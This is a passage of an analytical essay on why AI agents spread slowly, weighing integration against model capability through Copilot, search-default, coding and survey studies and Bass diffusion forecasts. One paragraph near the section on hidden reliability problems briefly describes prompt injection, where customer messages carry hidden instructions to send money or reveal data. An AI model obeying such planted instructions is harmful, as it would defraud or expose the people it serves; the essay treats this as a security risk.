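Workers who were offered Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the comparison group. That average includes people who hardly opened it. Dillon and colleagues estimate that regular users, who used Copilot in at least half the weeks, spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, or 31% less than the usual 11.7 hours.

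The second estimate comes from dividing the first by the increase in regular use that the licences caused. The published figures imply an increase of about 36 percentage points:

1.29 hours / 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours

This assumes that only regular users saved time. If people who used Copilot in a third of the weeks also saved time, the estimate of 3.6 hours is too high.

The saving also depends on what counts as time on email. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same programme, covered more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms and found a saving of only 12 minutes a week among everyone offered Copilot and about half an hour among those who used it.

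The earlier report counted only the minutes people spent reading emails, while the later one counted sessions, which continue through gaps of up to 15 minutes. Someone who opens three emails ten minutes apart may read for three minutes in total, but her session lasts more than twenty. Much of the 3.6 hours may therefore be time that workers used to spend switching between email and other work. Less switching is still a benefit, and regular users gained almost four hours a week in email-free blocks of at least half an hour.

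The content of workers' jobs barely changed. They replied to about as many email conversations as before and took the lead on about as many documents. They used Copilot most often in Teams, where it summarised meetings, but they spent as long in meetings as the comparison group did.

Dillon and colleagues suggest that people changed the habits they could change alone. A worker can reorganise her own inbox, but her team won't cancel its weekly meeting because she gets automatic summaries. The typical worker with Copilot had only one close colleague who also had it. The researchers found no clear difference in teams with more licences, but even in those teams only 37% of close colleagues had one on average. The experiment couldn't show what happens when a whole department gets the tool and reorganises around it. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

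### What the AI replaced

The value of adding AI to a routine also depends on what was there before. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, analysed seven experiments that a large online retail platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. The same technical team built all seven applications. The researchers had detailed sales data for five:

| Where the platform added AI | What the comparison group had | Change in sales |
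|---|---|---|
| Answers to shoppers' questions before a purchase | An automatic message that no help was available | +16.3% |
| Search queries in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Human descriptions, often minimal or missing | +2.1% |
| Marketing messages | About 2,000 messages written by staff | No clear effect |
| Titles of Google adverts | Titles written by sellers | No clear effect |

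For the other two, the platform's own analysts reported 15% more success in contesting disputed card payments and 5.2% higher customer satisfaction with translated live chats.

The 16.3% measures the gain from having a chatbot instead of no help. In further tests, the chatbot performed about as well as human staff. Shoppers who got the chatbot with human backup spent 11.5% more than those who got only human staff, although that result is statistically less certain. A company that already answers shoppers' questions should therefore expect a smaller gain than 16.3%.

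The advert titles put AI in a prominent place but brought no visible benefit. Nobody had adapted the model to advertising, and Fang and colleagues suspect that its titles left out words that attract shoppers.

These experiments measure sales, and the platform chose the AI for its customers, so they show little about how individuals adopt it. But they help explain why a company would extend AI to some routines before others. The platform grew from a handful of AI applications in 2023 to more than 60 in 2025.

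### Changing the default

The clearest randomized evidence on placement comes from search engines. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), 2,354 people, nearly all of whom normally used Google, installed a browser extension that recorded their searches.

The researchers asked one group to choose a default search engine and helped them set it. Only 1.2% of the Google users chose Microsoft's Bing. They offered another group $10 to make Bing the default for two days, and 81% accepted. Those who accepted received no further payment or instructions, but Bing still had a 46% share among them two months later.

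Of the people who stayed with Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered, and 38% said they preferred it. Experience seems to have changed some minds. The researchers paid another group to use Bing for two weeks and then asked them to choose. A third of those who had switched kept Bing, far more than the 1.2% who chose it without trying it.

Allcott and colleagues also reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people they paid, to make Bing worse. These users noticed and rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A fall of up to 9 points is also consistent with the data.

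In this experiment, placement had a large effect and quality a small one. This fits the strong version of the integration claim, in which capability hardly matters. It fits the threshold version equally well, because both search engines were good enough for most searches. The page showed the same results even when their order was reversed, and a poor result wastes a few seconds, while a wrong refund does much more harm.

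Defaults also affect the use of search engines more than the use of agents. Someone who types a query into the browser's search bar uses the default engine without deciding to. An agent that is on by default still needs a person to give it a task, and Alibaba's staff mostly worked without using the suggestions they were shown. The finding most likely to apply to agents is that many people like a product better once something has prompted them to try it.

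### Prescribing how people use the tool

A company can try to make AI part of a routine by telling employees how to work with it. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Everyone had Copilot, so the experiment changed the routine while keeping the tool the same. The football experiment in Sialkot similarly changed the incentives while keeping the die the same.

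The employees worked in pairs on a one-page plan. Half the pairs could use Copilot however they liked. The other half had to discuss the plan on a video call and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. Each group had 97 pairs, of which 93 in the first group and 71 in the second produced a document. The first group's documents also scored higher, at 15.6 out of 22 compared with 10.7.

The true effect on quality may be smaller than measured. The free pairs worked in the morning and the others in the afternoon, when people may have been tired. An AI model graded the documents and gave longer ones higher scores, and adjusting for length shrinks the gap by a third. Many pairs also failed to connect for their call, so the experiment partly tested whether people could set up a meeting. But such failures are common when a company introduces a new routine, so the result should include them.

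In a second task, half the employees learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" and the rest got standard training. Average scores didn't clearly differ between the groups. More of the "thought partner" group got full marks, but the researchers chose that measure after seeing how many employees had the maximum score. More than half of the "thought partner" group also handed in nothing.

After the first task, the two groups reported about the same likelihood of using AI in future. The study covered a single day, so it can't show whether they did. It does suggest that adding structure doesn't automatically improve integration. The drawbacks of a rule that forces people to coordinate can outweigh its benefits, even when they would happily use the tool on their own.

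### Why access trials can't isolate placement

The Copilot and Alibaba trials compared people who had built-in AI with people who didn't. Smaller trials made similar comparisons. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), for example, teaching assistants saw AI drafts of feedback for some homework but not the rest. A gain in such a trial combines the effect of the model with the effect of building it into the tool. In the Copilot study, the comparison group could open ChatGPT in a browser, but the researchers didn't track whether they did.

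A few studies come closer to isolating the effect of where the AI appears. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had 243 programmers solve short problems in an online code editor. Most had help from a model, either as autocomplete or in a chat window at the side. Three families of models appeared in both forms, so the study varied both the model and the setting, which is necessary to test their joint effect.

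The choice of model made more difference than whether help came as autocomplete or chat. Programmers without AI took 400 seconds per problem on average. Those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, while those with the weakest model took about 10 seconds more. Autocomplete and chat led to fairly similar performance when they used models from the same family. GPT-4o, which was tested only as chat, was no clear improvement on GPT-3.5, which would fit a capability threshold that GPT-3.5 had already passed. But each group had only around 30 people, too few to detect modest differences.

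These results have limited bearing on placement because both forms of help were inside the editor. Participants also had 35 minutes and used the tool the researchers assigned, so the study measured speed and not adoption.

Other experiments have similar limits. *Exploring Mobile Touch Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) compared a model inside a text editor with the same model on a chatbot screen. Both were in the same app and a button switched between them, which removed some of the friction that building the model into the editor is supposed to save. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) randomly assigned 800 people to prepare for a negotiation with no AI, an open chatbot or one of two structured workflows. It measured how well they prepared, not which tool they would use again.

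The largest difference in uptake between settings comes from education. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) estimates that students took up AI feedback 26.2% of the time when it was part of a revision workflow, 14.1% when it only appeared on the page and 0.1% when they had to ask for it. If students were not randomly assigned to these versions, some of the gap may come from differences between the students or their assignments. The students also had a course to complete, so they had more reason to follow a built-in step than an office worker would.

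None of these experiments, and apparently no other published trial, randomly assigns the host tool while keeping the model fixed and then records who is still using the agent months later.

### A trial that could settle the matter

Microsoft could have come close to isolating the effect of integration in its own programme by giving some workers only the separate Copilot chat and others only the version inside Outlook, Teams and Word.

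A fuller trial would randomly assign workers to one of three settings:

- A separate page, where they paste in whatever the agent needs.
- The same page, with connectors to their files and other programs.
- An agent inside their usual program, with exactly the same connectors.

Comparing the first two settings would show the effect of access, and comparing the last two would show the effect of placement. Most real products change access and placement at the same time.

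Each setting would need three models, because two can't reveal a threshold. One should be too weak for most of the work, one good enough and one clearly better. Hiding the models' names would stop people from choosing by reputation. Price, training and encouragement would have to be the same for everyone.

With three settings and three models, the trial has nine groups. In the invented example from the start, moving into the editor gained 2 users in every 100 with an older model and 9 with a newer one, a difference of 7 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

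n = (2.8 / 0.07)² × 0.193 ≈ 310 people

where 2.8 is the standard multiplier for that level of certainty and 0.193 is the sum of p(1 − p) over the four shares of users in the example. Nine groups come to roughly 2,800 people.

Colleagues copy one another, so it would be safer to randomly assign whole teams than individuals. With teams of ten whose members behave somewhat alike, that could nearly double the number of participants needed, to about 5,300, which is still fewer than the 7,137 in the Copilot experiment.

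Researchers should change participants' settings automatically and check later whether the changes lasted. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes plans to do both in a search engine experiment with fifteen conditions, including one in which a phone shortcut changes the default for the user. An agent trial should count weekly users, the tasks they hand over and how many of those tasks succeed. It should also run for about six months, because Copilot use was higher early on than later, and developers using Cursor took four to six weeks to start giving better models harder work.

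Six months is long enough for the models to fall well behind the newest ones. The researchers could therefore run a second test by giving a randomly chosen half of each group a new model midway and changing nothing else. That would show how much a better model helps people who already have the agent.

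## When is capability the thing that holds agents back?

Agents may be spreading slowly because they aren't good enough yet. This is a simpler explanation than permissions, habits and old software, which people who favour the integration claim tend to blame. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a writer and podcaster, makes this case in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", an excuse that hides how many abilities models still lack. He makes an exception for coding, where he accepts that AI already provides a lot of value.

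### The comparison with hiring

Companies don't rebuild their software or procedures for each person they hire. Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, experienced immigrants join an economy immediately. Byrnes expects that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could do the same.

Patel thinks that AI of this kind would be easier to take on than a person. It could read a company's messages and documents in minutes and pick up the skills of other AI workers already there. Hiring people is also risky, because employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, whereas a company could start another copy of a model it had already tested. If companies accept the cost and risk of hiring people, the smaller cost of adding AI shouldn't stop them, so Patel concludes that the models must not be capable enough yet.

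The main ability Patel finds missing is learning on the job. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thinks this answer misses why people are useful. Each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and it isn't worth building a training process for every small task in every laboratory. A new employee can learn the task from a few corrections.

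Patel also thinks companies would spend trillions of dollars on AI that could replace knowledge workers, who together earn tens of trillions a year. He put AI developers' revenue at about one ten-thousandth of those earnings.

### Replies to Patel

New employees fit in quickly partly because employers and lawmakers have already built contracts, logins, training and liability rules around people. Even so, a foreign-trained doctor, however skilled, usually can't practise until a licensing body approves her. Agents face similar restrictions. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Satya Nadella describes separating "intelligence from authority", with permissions and monitoring enforced outside the model. Under that policy, a better model alone doesn't give an agent more access.

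Revenue depends on price as well as usefulness, which weakens the revenue argument. If several developers sell agents that can do $100 worth of work, competition may push the price down to $2. Patel himself expects competition to stay fierce.

A more basic problem is that the hiring argument is about AI as able as a person. If such AI would spread very quickly, then the slow spread of today's agents suggests that they aren't that able. Few people who defend the integration claim would disagree, but that doesn't show that a better model would help today's agents spread faster than a better connector would. An agent can be far too unreliable to replace a programmer and still be much more useful to her in her editor than on a chat page. In a related reply to Patel, the commentator daveshap says that industry is not waiting for a "drop in" worker.

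Kapoor and Narayanan agree with Patel that agents lack the unwritten knowledge that organisations rely on, but the two sides disagree about who will supply it. If developers produce a model that learns from corrections, every customer could benefit within months, whereas the process could take many years if each company has to write down its own knowledge as skills and build its own connectors. Patel expects gradual progress, with human-level learning perhaps another five to ten years away, so his argument doesn't imply that agents will soon spread everywhere.

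### The drop-in worker

A *drop-in worker* is an AI agent that can take over work using the same screens, documents and messages as a person. The argument for expecting one is roughly that companies have already made their software usable by people, so an agent that can read a screen and operate a keyboard and mouse could use it too, including old programs that nobody has built a connector for. The agent could also read the staff handbook and ask a colleague when something is unclear. The company would need to give it a login and a task, as it would a new employee.

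This seriously challenges the integration claim because it implies that agents need less integration as models become more capable. In the delegation formula, a better model would both raise reliability and lower friction. The improvement would matter most for rare tasks. A shop might pay for a connector to a system it uses a thousand times a day, but not for one to a supplier's website it uses twice a month. An agent that can use the website without a connector makes that task worth delegating too.

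Even a perfect drop-in worker would need about as much integration as a person does. Somebody would still have to decide which accounts it may open and how much money it may spend. But these are mostly decisions rather than engineering projects, so a willing company could make them in a week.

A usability test gives some idea of how far two early agents were from this. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University watched 31 people use OpenAI's Operator or its rival Manus, both of which could operate websites and other software through a screen. Each participant tried two of three tasks, with 20 minutes for each. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and working out how best to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

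Participants generally completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, but the agents were difficult to work with. The agents didn't behave as people expected, acted as if users would trust them, and overwhelmed users with information. They also didn't adapt well to different ways of working together and were poor at the self-monitoring that good collaboration requires.

A better interface might fix some of these problems without a better model. But a competent new colleague would know when to ask a question and when to stop sending updates, so Patel could fairly count several of these problems as missing abilities, even when the agent completes the task.

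All the participants in the test were new to agents, so inexperience may have caused some of their trouble. The test also included no comparison with doing the tasks by hand. Since then, OpenAI has made Operator part of ChatGPT's agent, and models have improved a great deal.

### ChatGPT spread from its own website

ChatGPT is the most obvious example of AI spreading without being built into existing tools. It began as a separate website with no access to anyone's files, and it reached 100 million users within two months, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. It passed 900 million weekly users in February 2026. By December, it had more than 1.2 billion, of whom more than 100 million were paying, according to DoNews's *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

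This is strong evidence that people will make an extra effort to use a product that is useful enough. The effort was small, though, because opening a website is easy and OpenAI charged nothing for basic use. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had sold access to closely related models, mostly to developers, and far fewer people used them. Putting such a model in a free chat window greatly increased its use, so capability alone doesn't explain even this case.

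Most people use ChatGPT for things that need little integration. More than 70% of its use in mid-2025 was unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. Someone who wants a recipe or help with homework doesn't need an employer's permission or a connection to its accounting system.

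Little of ChatGPT's popularity has carried over to agents. In June 2026, hardly anyone with a personal OpenAI account was using Codex. Many of them had no code to write, but the gap shows that a chatbot's user count is a poor guide to how fast agents will spread.

### Copilot had the best placement

Microsoft 365 Copilot is built into office programs that hundreds of millions of people use. If that placement were enough, Copilot should have spread very quickly.

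Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million paid Copilot seats in July. That was up from 20 million a quarter earlier and equal to roughly 7% of the more than 450 million people with commercial Microsoft 365 subscriptions, according to Foley (2026) in *Microsoft*. Paid Microsoft 365 seats had reached 470 million by October (Redmond, 2026, *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*). Dividing July's Copilot seats by October's total gives 6.4%, but this is probably too low because Copilot is likely to have grown in between. Microsoft gave no updated user total in October (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

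Seven percent is a low share for a product so well placed, which counts against the strong version of the integration claim. But the share could be low for reasons other than Copilot's capability. The list price is $30 per user per month, and even with the 20% to 40% discounts many customers get, employers have to decide that Copilot is worth the money. Some subscriptions also belong to frontline workers, such as shop staff, who may have little use for Copilot. The 7% also counts seats that employers have paid for, whether or not anyone uses them.

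Copilot, the integrated product, was ahead of ChatGPT among businesses in early 2026. It had about 20 million paid seats that spring. In February, according to DoNews, ChatGPT had a little over 9 million paying business users and more than 50 million individual subscribers. Most of ChatGPT's 100 million paying users probably pay for themselves, so that total doesn't show that a separate website beats an integrated tool at work.

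Copilot's recent growth is better evidence that capability holds agents back than its low share is. Its placement had been good for years, yet its daily users increased more than fivefold in the year to October 2026. Microsoft also reported in July that user satisfaction had doubled over three quarters. Customers used to take months to get more than 80% of their users active each month, but by then they were taking days. During this period Copilot gained better models and Cowork, a feature that completes multi-step tasks.

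A better agent in the same programs is a plausible reason for much of this growth. But Microsoft also offered discounts, sold Copilot as part of a larger bundle, and signed up whole organisations at once. NHS England, for example, is giving it to 505,000 staff after a trial in which Microsoft says it saved people an average of 43 minutes a day. An employer's decision to adopt Copilot may depend on what the agent can do, but it gives staff access whether or not they were interested. Microsoft also brought several products together in Copilot, which may have changed who counts as a daily user. All these figures come from Microsoft.

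### Did coding agents take off after the models of late 2025?

If better models increase adoption of agents, the jump should be easiest to see in coding. Adoption did rise sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out in late 2025, both across GitHub and in OpenAI's records for Codex.

In October 2026 Microsoft, which owns GitHub, said that agents were opening more than a third of all pull requests there and that the number they opened had grown sixfold in six months. At a steady rate, that means doubling about every 2.3 months. If people opened as many pull requests in October as in April, the agents' share rose from about 8% to a third. Microsoft had said in July that one in three pull requests "involves" an agent, but that presumably includes pull requests an agent only helped with or reviewed, so the two figures don't show how the share changed over the summer.

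The timing is consistent with better models causing faster uptake, but new applications and prices arrived in the same period. Pull requests can also increase because the same people give agents more work, so the count reflects usage intensity as well as adoption.

Nor does continuous growth show that capability is unimportant. One might expect use to jump when a model becomes good enough and then level off, but "good enough" differs from person to person. Suppose that 100 programmers each have a minimum reliability below which an agent isn't worth using, and that these minimums are spread evenly between 60% and 100%. The number who would use an agent with reliability R is then

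users = 100 × (R − 0.6) / 0.4

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time is good enough for 25 of the programmers. At 80% it is good enough for 50, and at 90% for 75. Use rises steadily even though only capability has changed. It would jump suddenly only if many programmers had nearly the same minimum success rate. So capability could be the main cause of the smooth rise in how long people let Claude Code work.

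Integration can produce the same curve. If a better editor makes mistakes easier to catch and so lowers the success rate every programmer requires by 10 percentage points, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time becomes good enough for 50 programmers instead of 25. A 10-point improvement in the model would have the same effect, so the shape of a graph of users over time can't show which of the two caused the growth.

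### What people build agents to do

In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) studied which occupations' tasks people were building agents to do. They looked at skills, the saved instructions that tell an agent how to do a task. They started with 3.8 million skill files from public GitHub projects and kept 887,568 after removing files that were unusable, duplicated, not in English or unrelated to work.

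Lee and colleagues used a language model to turn each skill's description into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They did the same for 17,951 descriptions of work tasks from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Comparing two lists gives a similarity score, which is higher when the descriptions are closer in meaning. They averaged each task's similarity to all 887,568 skills, then averaged across the tasks in each occupation, giving more weight to more important tasks. If an occupation had two tasks with average similarities of 0.18 and 0.08, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, its index would be 0.14.

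They compared this index with three existing measures. A rank correlation of 1 means two measures put occupations in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Existing measure | What it rates | Rank correlation with the index |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How well tasks suit AI training by trial and error | 0.562 |
| Availability | Whether a language model with supporting software could at least halve the time a task takes | 0.469 |
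| Observed use | How much people use Claude for the occupation's tasks | 0.256 |

Lee and colleagues argue that trying a chatbot takes almost no effort, but writing a skill takes enough that people do it only where the technology can dependably do the work. They suggest that complementary investments in training and reorganisation may matter less than economists expect, at least in the early adoption of agents.

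The correlations don't establish that, because none of the three measures tracks integration directly. They show that the index is closer to a rating of what AI can do (0.56) than to a record of what people ask Claude to do (0.26). The availability measure comes closest to integration, since it assumes supporting software, and its correlation with the index isn't much lower than capability's. Lee and colleagues found that capability, together with wages and education, explained 58% of the variation in the index, compared with 55% when availability replaced capability and 50% when observed use did.

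The people in the study had also solved most of their integration problems. Anyone who publishes a skill on GitHub probably has an agent with access to files and knows how to set it up. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the people they studied are technically sophisticated early adopters. When everyone in a group has access, access can't explain much of the difference in what they do, just as seed quality explained little of the difference between areas in Griliches's corn study.

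The index itself is a rather indirect measure of delegation. Averaging a task's similarity to every skill is mathematically the same as comparing the task with one average skill. Suppose that lawyers published 1,000 skills for reviewing contracts, each with a similarity of 0.8 to that task instead of a more typical 0.1. The task's score would rise by

1,000 × (0.8 − 0.1) / 887,568 ≈ 0.0008

which is tiny on an index that runs from 0.04 to 0.19. A large increase in lawyers' use of agents could therefore leave their score almost unchanged. Meanwhile, industrial production managers have the same score as managers of computer systems, 0.171. This may have more to do with how O*NET words their tasks than with heavy use of agents in factories.

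Shared wording could also inflate the index's correlation with capability, because AI models produced the capability scores by reading the same O*NET task descriptions that the index uses. The measure of Claude use, by contrast, comes from what people did. It is also close to zero for at least half of occupations, so there is little difference in rank among them for the index to match.

The results were similar for about 53,000 skills from Manus's marketplace, so they don't depend on GitHub alone. But the study covers a single point in time, and people may never run the skills they publish. It offers moderate evidence that people build agents mainly for work that models can do, which counts against the strong version of the integration claim. It can't show whether better models or better access would make agents spread faster.

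In at least one case, something other than capability seems to hold agents back. Among occupations that require a master's degree or more, the index falls as pay rises, and the availability of AI tools doesn't explain this. Lee and colleagues suggest that such work may be hard to write down, or that professionals may choose not to automate it. I expect hands-on work is also part of the reason, since oral surgeons, podiatrists, dermatologists and dentists are all among the twenty lowest-scoring occupations.

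### Fewer companies plan to drop human review

Surveys can at least ask people who deploy agents what is stopping them. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat, which asked whether organisations let agents change live systems based on automated tests, without human review. Among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, the share already allowing this for some changes, or building towards it within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August.

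The 56% is made up of the 32% of organisations that already allowed changes without human approval and the 24% that were working towards it, so most organisations still had a person approve every change. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them from organisations with autonomous agents. A random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. But the respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and different people answered each month. August's group included more people with the final say on AI purchases, but the share fell among them too, from 88% to 61%.

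The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that quickly, so the two groups of respondents may have differed in other ways, which may also explain some of the fall in trust. The August figures are probably more useful by themselves than as evidence of a trend.

If the fall is real, companies may have learned more about how reliable their agents were, since the models can't have got worse between July and August. Of the respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that an agent or other AI feature had passed those tests and then caused a failure that affected customers within the past year. Because of such failures, a company might keep human review even when its agents do well in tests. The 61% figure doesn't measure how often agents fail, because one failure in the year is enough to count.

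### How an "integration problem" can conceal poor reliability

Companies' reasons for not using an agent often sound organisational. For example, the security team refused permission, or nobody had designed a review process. These answers are usually true, but they may describe where a project stopped rather than why it stopped there.

Suppose the online shop wants an agent to handle 1,000 refund requests a day, and the agent gets 2% of them wrong. That is 20 mistakes a day, so the accounts team insists on checking every decision. At two minutes each, the checks take 33 hours a day, which is full-time work for about four people. The shop drops the project, and its manager says in a survey that the agent didn't fit the company's approval process. If the agent got only 0.02% wrong, it would make one mistake every five days. The team might then be happy to check a small sample, and the same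 approval process would no longer be much of an obstacle.

A security restriction can look like an integration problem when the underlying cause is a weakness in the model. An agent that reads customers' messages may come across one containing hidden instructions to send money or reveal data, an attack called *prompt injection*. A security team may refuse to connect the agent to the payment system because of this risk, but it might agree if the model could reliably ignore such instructions.

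This makes the strongest versions of the opposing view hard to accept. Costa (2026) argues in *The Deployment Wall* that the barrier for companies is deployment, not intelligence. He cites a finding from MIT's Project NANDA that about 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit. In his model, a project must pass six stages: choosing a model, integration, governance, redesigning work, adoption and producing value. If 60% of projects survived each stage, only 0.6⁶, or just under 5%, would complete all six.

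The arithmetic shows that modest losses at each stage add up to a low success rate, but not what causes those losses. Costa says that his rates for each stage are illustrative. His model deals with capability mainly in the first stage, where a company picks an AI model and shows that the idea is feasible. An agent could do well in that demonstration and then fail at the governance stage because it makes too many mistakes in real use, which Costa's model would count as an organisational failure.

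Costa also argues that leading models now get such similar scores that a company's choice between them rarely decides whether a project succeeds. He may well be right, but if all the leading models are too unreliable for a task, switching between them won't help, though a better generation of models might. Costa works for HCLTech, a technology services company, and bases his framework partly on his experience of deploying AI for clients. He accepts that model quality may matter more for very small organisations, which have simpler data and fewer rules to follow.

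A manager may also make the opposite mistake and report that an agent is unreliable when it lacks access to the records it needs. For example, an agent that can't access the payment system has to guess whether a customer was charged twice, and using a better model wouldn't change that.

Surveys could separate these cases by asking companies whether they would use the agent if it made a tenth as many mistakes but had the same access, and whether they would use it if it had all the access it needed but made just as many mistakes. A company that answers yes only to the first question is waiting for reliability, and one that answers yes only to the second is waiting for integration. If a company would need both changes, neither reliability nor integration alone explains the delay.

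People aren't always good at predicting what they would do, so a short trial would be better. The shop could give the agent read-only access to payment records for a week, let it propose refunds without sending them, and have staff handle every request as usual. If the agent's proposals become much more accurate, missing access was a large part of the problem. If they don't, the shop can wait for a better model before paying for a permanent connector.

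## How can the uptake of agents be forecast?

Forecasts of how a new product will spread often start from the Bass model, which the marketing researcher Frank Bass published in 1969. It has three parameters:

- *p* is the rate at which people adopt independently of others, for instance because they come across the product themselves.
- *q* is the strength of imitation, which matters more as more people adopt.
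- *m* is the number of people who will eventually adopt.

Let F be the share of those m people who have adopted so far. Among the rest, the rate of adoption at any moment is p + qF. If nobody has the product at the start, the share after t years is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

and the number of adopters is m × F(t). Griliches's curve for hybrid corn has a similar S shape but no p, so its growth always depends on how much has already spread.

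Setting F to one half and solving for t gives ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q) years. The values in this table are illustrative:

| | p | q | Years until half have adopted | Share adopted after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.03 | 0.38 | 6.6 | 15% |
| Agent on by default | 0.10 | 0.38 | 3.7 | 40% |
| Stronger imitation | 0.03 | 0.60 | 4.9 | 21% |

A company that turns an agent on by default might raise p, because people find it without hearing about it from a colleague. Sharing the agent's results where the whole team sees them might raise q. In the table, p more than triples in the second row while q rises by only 58% in the third, so the table doesn't show that defaults matter more than imitation.

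### The ceiling is the hardest part to estimate

A better model may raise m instead, by making agents good enough for people who previously had no use for them. Suppose m rises from 40 to 60 workers in every 100. Half of the eventual adopters still adopt within 6.6 years, but there are 50% more adopters at every date. A researcher who compared only the time to the halfway point would miss this increase.

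The three parameters don't neatly separate capability from integration, though. People may recommend a more capable agent more often, which raises q, and easier integration can make an agent worthwhile for more people, which raises m.

Early data seldom show how high m is. One workforce might have m = 100, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, and another m = 50, p = 0.059 and q = 0.46. Both would have about 4 adopters after one year, 9 after two and 15 after three. After five years the first would have 33 and the second 29, a difference a forecaster could easily mistake for noise. After ten years the first would have 81 and the second 48.

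The ceiling on uptake may also move. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, argue that Bass-type models suit AI poorly because they treat each technology's path as relatively independent. In their alternative, growth in related technologies raises a technology's ceiling. New connectors, for example, could raise the ceiling for agents by opening up more kinds of work. Their model also produces chaotic booms and busts when investment or this spillover between technologies is too strong. The model is theoretical, and they compare it with broad trends in computing and with trading in digital collectibles, so it gives no date for a bust in agents, but it is a good reason not to assume that uptake will only rise.

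### Counting adopters misses most of the growth

The Bass curve tracks how many people have adopted an agent, so it misses growth in the work each adopter gives it, even if that work increases tenfold. If adoption rises from 90% to 95% of a company's engineers while the average work per adopter doubles, the agents' total work grows by 111%, but the curve shows only the five-point rise in adoption.

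Surveys of AI in general find high adoption but light use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. 69% of their firms actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) analyses a survey in which 41% of US workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week.

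Daily use in that survey had grown by 32% in a year, about as fast as use of any kind. Intensity of use could still have grown rapidly, because a worker who goes from asking one short question a day to running six hours of agent work counts as a daily user both times. A forecast of agent use needs at least two curves, one for the number of users and another for how much work each user gives to agents.

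### What official surveys count as use

Official statistics are the natural starting point for a forecast, but their estimates differ widely. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the US Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) also weights the Census answers by each firm's number of employees. For Europe, Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports the count by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office.

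| What the figure measures | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employer businesses that used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 24.6% | September–October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| The same question in an earlier period | 18% | November 2025–January 2026 | Bonney and colleagues |
| The same period, weighted by employees | 32% | November 2025–January 2026 | Bonney and colleagues |
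| US workforce employed at firms whose executives report AI use | 78% | November 2025 | Allen |
| EU businesses with at least 10 employees that used AI technologies | 20% | 2025 | Cyprus Mail |

Weighting can greatly change the measured rate of AI adoption. An economy might have nine firms with 10 employees each and one with 910. If only the large firm uses AI, and 200 of its employees do so, then 10% of firms use AI, 91% of employees work at a firm that uses it, and 20% of employees use it themselves.

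Allen thinks such differences in who and what the surveys count probably explain a considerable share of the gap between 18% and 78%. But weighting by employees raises the Census result only from 18% to 32%, closing 14 of the 60 points. Other causes Allen lists may explain much of the rest. For example, Census respondents may think the question refers only to substantial use, and senior executives may feel pressure to say their firm uses AI.

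A change in a survey's wording can look like a change in AI use. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, reports that the Census Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services" until November 2025 and then about use in "any of its business functions". In manufacturing, reported use rose by 159% between the old series and the new one. A forecaster who fitted one curve through both would mistake the effect of the new wording for a surge in use. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which seems to have affected the results much less. The national figure was 24.6% before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0%.

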